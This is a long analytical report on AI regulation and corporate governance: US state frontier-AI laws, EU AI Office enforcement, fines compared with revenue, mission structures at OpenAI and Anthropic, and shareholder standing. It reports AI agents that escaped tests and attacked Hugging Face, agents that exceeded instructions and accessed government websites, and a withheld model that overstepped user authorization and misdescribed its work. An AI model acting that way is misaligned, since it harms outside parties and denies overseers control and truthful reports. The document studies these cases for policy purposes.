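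*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

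SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel and pass their reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who have received such a report can't easily claim ignorance if they are accused of breaching their oversight duty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same companies and copies most of these requirements. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will pay for the office, which can write further rules.

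New York forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. Hadfield's proposed register would give the government much more information. A company that fails to file a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

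Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, in July 2026. It uses the same definition of a large developer and adds an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Companies must file a disclosure statement from January 2027 but do not need a published framework or an auditor until January 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has obeyed the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework promises little could still get a clean report.

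Only the state attorneys general can seek the fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In California and New York, a company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

Legislators had considered stronger rules. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, though the developer would have decided whether its own model posed that risk. The final text omits both this ban and the annual independent audit described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The California State Assembly considered a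 draft of SB 53 that required audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop, but the final version left them out too. Illinois has revived the audit requirement that New York and California dropped.

### Whether the states' laws cover the Hugging Face break-in

The reporting rules are narrow. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to qualify, because it injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

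The remaining category comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes such behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a test of how well they could attack computer systems. A state could reply that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI and escape. So it is unclear whether a developer would have to report the industry's best-known accident so far.

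These laws would not require the developer to tell the victim, even about a reportable incident. The report goes to the state, which keeps it out of public records. Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion for itself. Aviation's reporting rules work better because they also encourage people to report near misses.

### The EU's powers and their first test

The EU's AI Act reaches further. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. As the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains, every provider must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of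 control, and report serious incidents. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to reduce a risk. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a company for withholding information or access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

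The summer's break-ins gave the AI Office its first serious case. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October, the office sent both companies formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The EU had therefore not opened a formal investigation nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

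The case may fail because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin cites lawyers who doubt that the Act covers testing at all. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would not apply to the stage at which these accidents happened. California's law, by contrast, explicitly requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, although its fines are far smaller.

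The AI Office also has few people for this work. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two staff categories may not match exactly, but the office is plainly small for a body that may have to investigate two of the largest AI developers at once. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on incidents of lost control.

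### Federal law in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent law, and the Trump administration has opposed the states' efforts. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order announcing a national policy of minimally burdensome AI regulation. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* identifies the order as a possible source of federal opposition to that law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Illinois passed its law seven months later despite the administration's objections. But Congress could override all three state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

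Other federal proposals would add rules. DLA Piper (2026) describes one under which the federal government would license the private bodies that audit large developers, much as Ball suggested. Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike nuclear regulators, who license reactors that meet their standards, it would forbid the most powerful systems outright. The bill has not become law.

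### Fines compared with revenue

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in a little over ten minutes. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois represents about half an hour's revenue. A fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. (The EU calculates its cap from the previous financial year, so the real figure for a company that is growing fast would be lower.)

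Suppose a developer could earn an extra $2 billion by breaking its own framework and releasing a model three months early. California's fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.05% of the gain. If the state could prove a hundred separate violations, the fines would total $100 million, or 5% of the gain. The EU's $1.5 billion fine would equal three-quarters of the gain, which would still leave the company $500 million better off.

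A violation would have consequences beyond these fines. Even a small fine can change the advice directors get from their lawyers. The publicity would also hurt the company, and the Commission's power to keep a model off the European market could cost it far more than any fine. But the American fines are a negligible penalty for putting outsiders at risk.

### Progress on the five constraints

The table compares these laws with the five constraints on nuclear power, banking and aviation.

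| Constraint | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before operating | Absent. New York will require a filing but no proof of safety | Absent. The Commission can restrict a model but does not approve it first |
| Continuing inspection | Absent until Illinois's audits start in 2028, then partial | Partial. The AI Office can demand access to a model |
| Liability backed by insurance or capital | Absent. Victims can sue, but these laws do not make developers insure | Absent. The AI Act does not require insurance |
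| Compulsory accident reports | Partial. The definition leaves out most near misses | Partial. It is uncertain whether accidents in testing count |
| Professional norms | Partial. Two developers have invited evaluators inside | Partial. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code |

Liability law has changed least. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, it relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, neither of which was designed for AI. A win for the state would support the view that old law can handle new technology, but it would not ensure that a developer could pay for a much larger disaster.

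### Public opinion and outside evaluators

Anthropic's claim in 2023 covered social norms as well as law. The American public is now uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Such opinions can influence legislators, but they restrain a company directly only if customers leave or employees refuse to work there, and the polls did not measure either.

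Some executives have also asked for restraint. According to CBS News, Dario Amodei said in 2026 that the industry needs to "slow down" and let outsiders evaluate its models, and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and Trump called such worries a "hoax". The industry does not yet have a settled norm, since its leaders disagree so openly. A developer that slowed down alone would also lose business to rivals, so Amodei and Altman can sincerely support a general slowdown without slowing down first.

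The arrangements with outside evaluators are more concrete. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

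METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and not because of the company's safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which outsiders could not have learned from a published framework.

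The comparison with bank examiners is limited because a bank can't send its examiners away. None of the three state laws requires a developer to give evaluators this kind of access, so Anthropic and OpenAI could let the arrangements lapse unless their contracts prevent it. Executives can drop their calls for a slowdown at any time. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, and Meta never signed it, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). A company can also refuse to cooperate with METR's next review, though it can't retract one that METR has already published.

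SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to quietly abandon outside evaluation, which had been purely voluntary. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also faces a fine if it misleads the public about whether it is following the framework. Anthropic could therefore promise outside evaluation in its framework and later drop it, but it would have to publish the change and explain why.

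### How far the gap has closed

In the law's defence, three years is not long. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, had to revise it after ChatGPT appeared, and can now inspect the most advanced models. Three US states have adopted nearly the same rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a de facto national standard because developers sell their models across the country. In California, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions to keep up with the technology.

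But the technology has changed more. When Hadfield and her colleagues proposed a register in July 2023, they set its threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to. The laws passed since then might not have required OpenAI to report the attack, and none would have required it to get permission for the test involved. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might also become dangerous and need further legislation.

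The second reading seems more accurate on preventing harm. Anthropic could no longer say that the law ignores frontier AI, and its claim is much weaker on disclosure than it was in 2023. On permission and insured liability, the claim is about as true as when Anthropic made it.

There would be better evidence that the gap had closed if a regulator delayed a release or a dangerous test against a developer's wishes and the courts upheld its decision. Developers would also need to be required to carry insurance or capital in proportion to the harm they could do, and to report near misses promptly to the authorities and the victims. Some evidence will come soon. If the Commission decides that the research exemption protects OpenAI and Anthropic, Europe will still lack a rule for accidents in testing. From January 2027, California must also publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents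 it has reviewed. If the first summary contains no incidents, after a year in which both companies' agents broke into other organisations, the state's definition is too narrow.

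## Whether mission structures change what companies do when it costs them

Current law leaves developers to make most decisions about testing and releasing their models, so Anthropic's argument depends on whether a company with a mission structure decides differently when caution is expensive. Good behaviour alone doesn't prove that it does, because a careful chief executive might hold back a dangerous model at any kind of company, and so might a less idealistic one who feared lawsuits. To attribute the decision to the structure, one would need to know what the company gave up, who made the decision, and whether the same people would have decided otherwise at an ordinary company.

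### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for how it described its work to them. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and CBS News reports that Jain saw a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

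The decision left OpenAI without an upgrade just before its annual developers' conference. But the company had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Hypothetically, if the upgrade would have raised annual revenue of $50 billion by 5%, waiting two months for a replacement would have cost about $400 million.

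But releasing the model may not have been more profitable. Businesses that give an AI agent access to their files and accounts don't want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also still dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, and executives from the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. An ordinary board could have approved the delay just to protect the company's reputation.

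The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025), but public accounts suggest that managers delayed the model. Jain gave the reasons, and Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Neither Beaumont nor CBS News mentions the committee. Managers decide first under OpenAI's policy, so they probably stopped the model before the committee had to.

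The committee may still have had some influence. Its requests for information had delayed other models, and managers who expect a refusal have less reason to ask for approval. But outsiders can't tell from the decision whether anyone considered the committee.

Over the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tougher security standards caused significant costs and delays to research. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded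 their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the summer delay without mentioning the committee. It relies on the company's Preparedness Framework, which calls for stronger safeguards once a model's abilities reach a "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An ordinary company could adopt the same policy, so the delay is better evidence for written safety thresholds than for nonprofit control.

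Even the thresholds did less than they could have. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had intended to specify safeguards for such models before any reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not done so when Astra reached that level, so it had to improvise.

The resulting model, Astra, behaved better in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running research efforts, so the pause may account for little of it.

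### Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer conflict between principle and money. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

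On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

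The total cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. A rough guide to the size of such deals is OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million according to Mukunda's Bloomberg column, *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*. A $200 million contract would equal 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.2 billion according to share-offering documents cited in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). The designation could cost far more if it led other government suppliers to stop using Claude.

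Mukunda describes the refusal as the company's own and doesn't mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public benefit form made the decision easier to defend, but an ordinary board could have justified the same choice by arguing that its employees and customers valued the restrictions. The trust was little help once the government retaliated, because Anthropic had designed it to counter pressure from investors, and the government was a customer that could label the company a threat.

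Despite its refusal, Anthropic was evidently willing to do some military work. Mukunda mentions reports that American forces used its systems in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear whether OpenAI's foundation had any say over such work. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

Anthropic also gave up sales earlier in 2026, when it judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release. Mythos could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access so they could fix the flaws, though unauthorized users later gained access too. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) objects that Anthropic decided all this alone. The complaint is about the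 absence of a regulator, but "Anthropic" could mean the founders, the board or the trustees, and the decision would be evidence that the trust works only if the trustees made it.

### Safety policies that loosened and tightened

A published safety policy commits a company to future sacrifices, but the company can avoid them by revising the policy first. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. No company scored above a C+ in the institute's AI Safety Index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

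Anthropic and OpenAI have mission guardians, while Google DeepMind and Meta do not. All four are on the list of companies that loosened their policies, which suggests that guardians don't reliably prevent loosening. The guardians may still have limited the changes, but the list is not enough to tell whether they did.

OpenAI's most notable change came in May 2026, when it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with outsiders to test its models and safeguards, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, but the new one mostly covers those it releases, and the models that attacked Hugging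 Face two months later were still in testing.

OpenAI had an obvious legal reason to promise less, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The older policy remains in effect, so the company hasn't necessarily become less careful. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, considered that framework less comprehensive than the company's main policy. Both companies thus kept their fuller promises separate from the document they wrote for regulators, as a cautious lawyer would advise any company to do.

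OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face attack. Its systems for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on the tests that led to the break-in. In August it extended monitoring to more of its models' activity and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If an alert indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

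These are substantial changes, but they followed a public accident that would have forced almost any company to act. OpenAI also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable case for the move. Specialists may be more useful alongside the engineers who build the models than in a central office whose warnings nobody acts on. The effect on safety will depend on how much those specialists can still slow a project.

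Companies can also try to change the law that binds them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model's training only by persuading a particular federal court that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any halt would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

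A developer can have honest reasons to want one national law and strong protection against arbitrary orders. The draft would also give the federal government a dedicated power to stop training, which no American law now provides. But in 2023 Anthropic justified its unusual governance by arguing that the law had not caught up, and the draft would undo much of what three states have since done to close that gap. A trust that put the public first might be expected to take an interest in the proposal, but it is not known whether the trustees discussed it.

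### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

*Public Good or Private Gain?*, a November 2026 study by Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compares the business structures of three AI developers with their conduct. It was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The study contrasts Anthropic and OpenAI with Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI has also changed its structure twice, so its conduct can be compared before and after those changes.

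According to Lévesque, all three companies started from the idea that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, but they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this mainly to the cost of the technology. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company that has to keep asking investors for money can't disappoint them for long, whatever its charter permits. Lévesque predicts in *Coming Soon* (2026), her announcement of the study, that stock-market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

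Her conclusion is too strong if she means every conflict. Anthropic did not back down to keep the Pentagon's business, and OpenAI did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If both decisions can be explained as protecting long-term value, almost no behaviour could count against the theory. The announcement also makes a more modest claim, that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions. This claim fits the evidence much better, because no guardian is known to have forced a decision in any of these cases.

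Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self is useful because its legal form changed while its history and some of its leaders stayed the same. But its need for money and the strength of its rivals changed too. The order of events also makes the new form harder to blame. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments by the time of Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, when the nonprofit still had full control and the caps on profit were still in place.

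### How the companies' written policies score

Companies with mission guardians do score better on their written safety policies. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted parts. Three cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and the fourth covers governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

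The table shows six of the companies. The last column averages the three parts other than governance.

| Developer | Structure when it wrote the policy | Overall score | Governance | Other three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 21% | 15% | 23% |
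| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| xAI | Uncertain | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second of the 12. A random ranking would put these two on top only one time in 66, so luck is not a good explanation. But some of their lead may be circular, because the governance score rewards features such as independent oversight and board involvement, which these companies had set out to redesign. Without the governance score, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6, and OpenAI's shrinks from 13 to about 10.

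All the scores are low. Even a company that copied every best practice in the industry would have scored only 54%. Under many policies, a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, but it is unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A policy without such a definition gives a guardian little to enforce when managers want to go ahead.

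The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. xAI promised in its policy to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. An early draft of the policy set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025, and the final policy, published the next month, no longer contained them. A company with excellent private procedures could also score badly because it published little about them.

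Good drafting can raise a score without any change of ownership. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write its policy. Scores also depend on what is measured. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, although the two were almost level in SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI's figures are already dated, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored.

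xAI could have been a useful test of the public benefit form without a strong guardian. The Elysian describes it as a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. Elon Musk later merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, which he had moved from Delaware to Texas, according to Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*. Musk controls a clear majority of SpaceX's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. It is uncertain whether xAI still had the public benefit form when it published its safety policy in August 2025. If it did, its score of 16% suggests that the form does little by itself. If it had already given the form up, the episode would show how easily a controlling founder can do so.

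### Why the founders confuse the comparison

Only two leading developers have guardians with real power over the board, and those guardians differ in almost every respect. With so few companies, the effect of structure would be hard to isolate even if the differences between companies were large. More companies would not solve the main problem, which is that the same founders chose both the structure and the conduct. Fan and Nguyen trace the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about AI safety. People with those concerns would probably write more careful safety policies at an ordinary company too.

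Suppose companies whose founders worry about safety would score 32% with or without a trust, and other companies would score 20%. If only the worried founders set up trusts, companies with trusts would lead by 12 points even though the trusts had no effect. The actual gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about that size, so we can't tell from the scores whether a trust changes what a company does or merely reflects what its founders already wanted.

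Staff are another possible explanation. Wiblin argues that many people at these companies want to do the right thing and that managers fear losing them. Anthropic and OpenAI may attract more such people than Google or Meta. If so, a mission would help with recruitment even if the guardians never acted, but this differs from the benefit Anthropic described in 2023. It is also less dependable, because the employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 wanted their chief executive back and had a lot of money at stake.

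Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. A trust might have its greatest effect by privately persuading managers to drop a plan, and outsiders would not know. A company might also announce one expensive act of restraint while quietly approving ten risky releases. The known cases are probably a biased sample, because companies have good reason to publicize decisions that make them look responsible.

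### What would be stronger evidence

The best evidence would be a recorded veto. Suppose Anthropic's managers recommended a release they expected to earn $2 billion, the directors chosen by the trust voted it down, and the founders and employees left the trust in place. That would show that the trust could change a decision at a known cost without being removed for it. A record of trustees who objected and lost would be almost as informative. Neither kind of record is public at present.

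The two delays that OpenAI's committee formally requested come closest to showing that a mission structure can override a company's commercial interests, but nothing public shows whether managers had wanted to go ahead. The managers' lack of pushback could mean that they respected the committee's authority or that they had already planned to wait. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to publish an annual report on progress toward its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include in it when and how the committee used its powers.

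Changes that the founders did not time to their own advantage would help separate their influence from the structure's. If several of Anthropic's founders left and the company kept refusing profitable but dangerous work, the trust would deserve more of the credit. A law that required some developers, but not other similar ones, to appoint independent guardians would provide even better evidence, because the companies it covered would have guardians whether or not their founders wanted them.

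## Who can hold a company to its stated purpose

Enforcing a company's stated purpose matters once its founders have left or changed their minds. Only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, can enforce it. Very few people have standing to claim that an AI company has neglected its mission, and most of them are shareholders.

### Stockholders with $2 million in shares

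Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue over whether the directors of a public benefit corporation balanced the three interests. The minimum is 2% of the shares at a private company, and the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of stock at a company listed on a national exchange. CNA notes that investors can pool their shares to reach it. The older wording, reproduced in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), allowed stockholders who met the minimum to bring derivative suits, which are suits on the company's behalf. The present wording bars "any other type of action" by stockholders below the minimum, so a small investor can't get around it by suing in their own name.

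Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). At that price, the $2 million minimum stake is 24,097 shares. The valuations in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* imply that the company has about 18 billion shares, so the 2% required before the listing would have been roughly 360 million shares, worth $30 billion. The listing therefore made the minimum stake about 15,000 times smaller. Under the 2% rule, even Tom Brown, a founder with about 1.6% of the company, would have needed another shareholder to join him. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it was worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation.

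An advocacy group could now buy $2 million of Anthropic stock, sue, and sell the stock afterwards. If the suit stopped a release worth $2 billion to the company, the group would lose less than $3,000 on its stock.

To bring a derivative suit, the group must have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so it would have to buy them before the dispute arose. It would also face the usual requirement to take its complaint to the board first. The safe harbor would probably protect directors who had studied the danger before approving the release. Even if the group won, the directors might owe no damages. The most likely remedy would be an order to consider the matter properly, after which they could approve the release again.

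Ordinary investors have even less reason to try, because they share in the profit from a risky release. They could also use the same section to sue Anthropic's board for being too cautious, since stockholders' returns are one of the interests that directors must balance. The MPower investors, for example, sued over price. Brian Israel, Anthropic's former general counsel, told TIME that the legal form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

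Asking for documents may be a more promising use of a small stake. A stockholder with a proper purpose can inspect certain formal records, such as board minutes, and the $2 million threshold appears not to apply. If the minutes on a dangerous release contained no mention of the public, they would be better evidence than the MPower investors had. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to publish so little.

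### What a stock-market listing adds

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute ends with ways advocates can hold AI companies to their commitments. Lévesque expects stock-market listings to allow shareholder activism and make companies more accountable under securities law.

Activism will be difficult at Anthropic because any four founders can defeat a stockholder proposal. But a proposal that fails can still embarrass a company into acting. If holders of 80% of Anthropic's public shares backed one, the founders could still defeat it, but they would have to explain why they had opposed so many of their investors.

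Securities law is a bigger financial threat. Investors who lost money because a company misled them don't need $2 million in stock to sue. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it never released a model without a certain safety test, and its stock price fell 10% when this turned out to be false. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors would have lost $150 billion on paper. They couldn't recover nearly that much, but even a small part of it would far exceed the fines in the state safety laws. If the company had never mentioned the test to investors, it could have dropped it with much less risk of being sued.

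In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates stock markets, require listed companies to report AI incidents and to explain each year how they govern AI and manage its risks. The incident rule would resemble one in place since 2023, which requires these companies to report important cyber incidents within four days. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the agency specify which AI incidents count, such as systematic model failures and errors that force a company to compensate or assist many customers.

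The public would learn more under such a rule, but companies would still have to report only incidents that matter to investors. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used at most $15 million of computing, or 0.03% of a year's revenue at its recent rate. A listed company might decide that a similar attack on an outsider was too small to report, at least until someone sued.

### Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders stole a charity

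OpenAI took donations before it took investment, so its donors are potential claimants of a kind that Anthropic lacks. Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in February 2024, alleging that they "stole a charity" and unjustly enriched themselves by adding a for-profit arm. He also accused Microsoft of aiding them through its investments.

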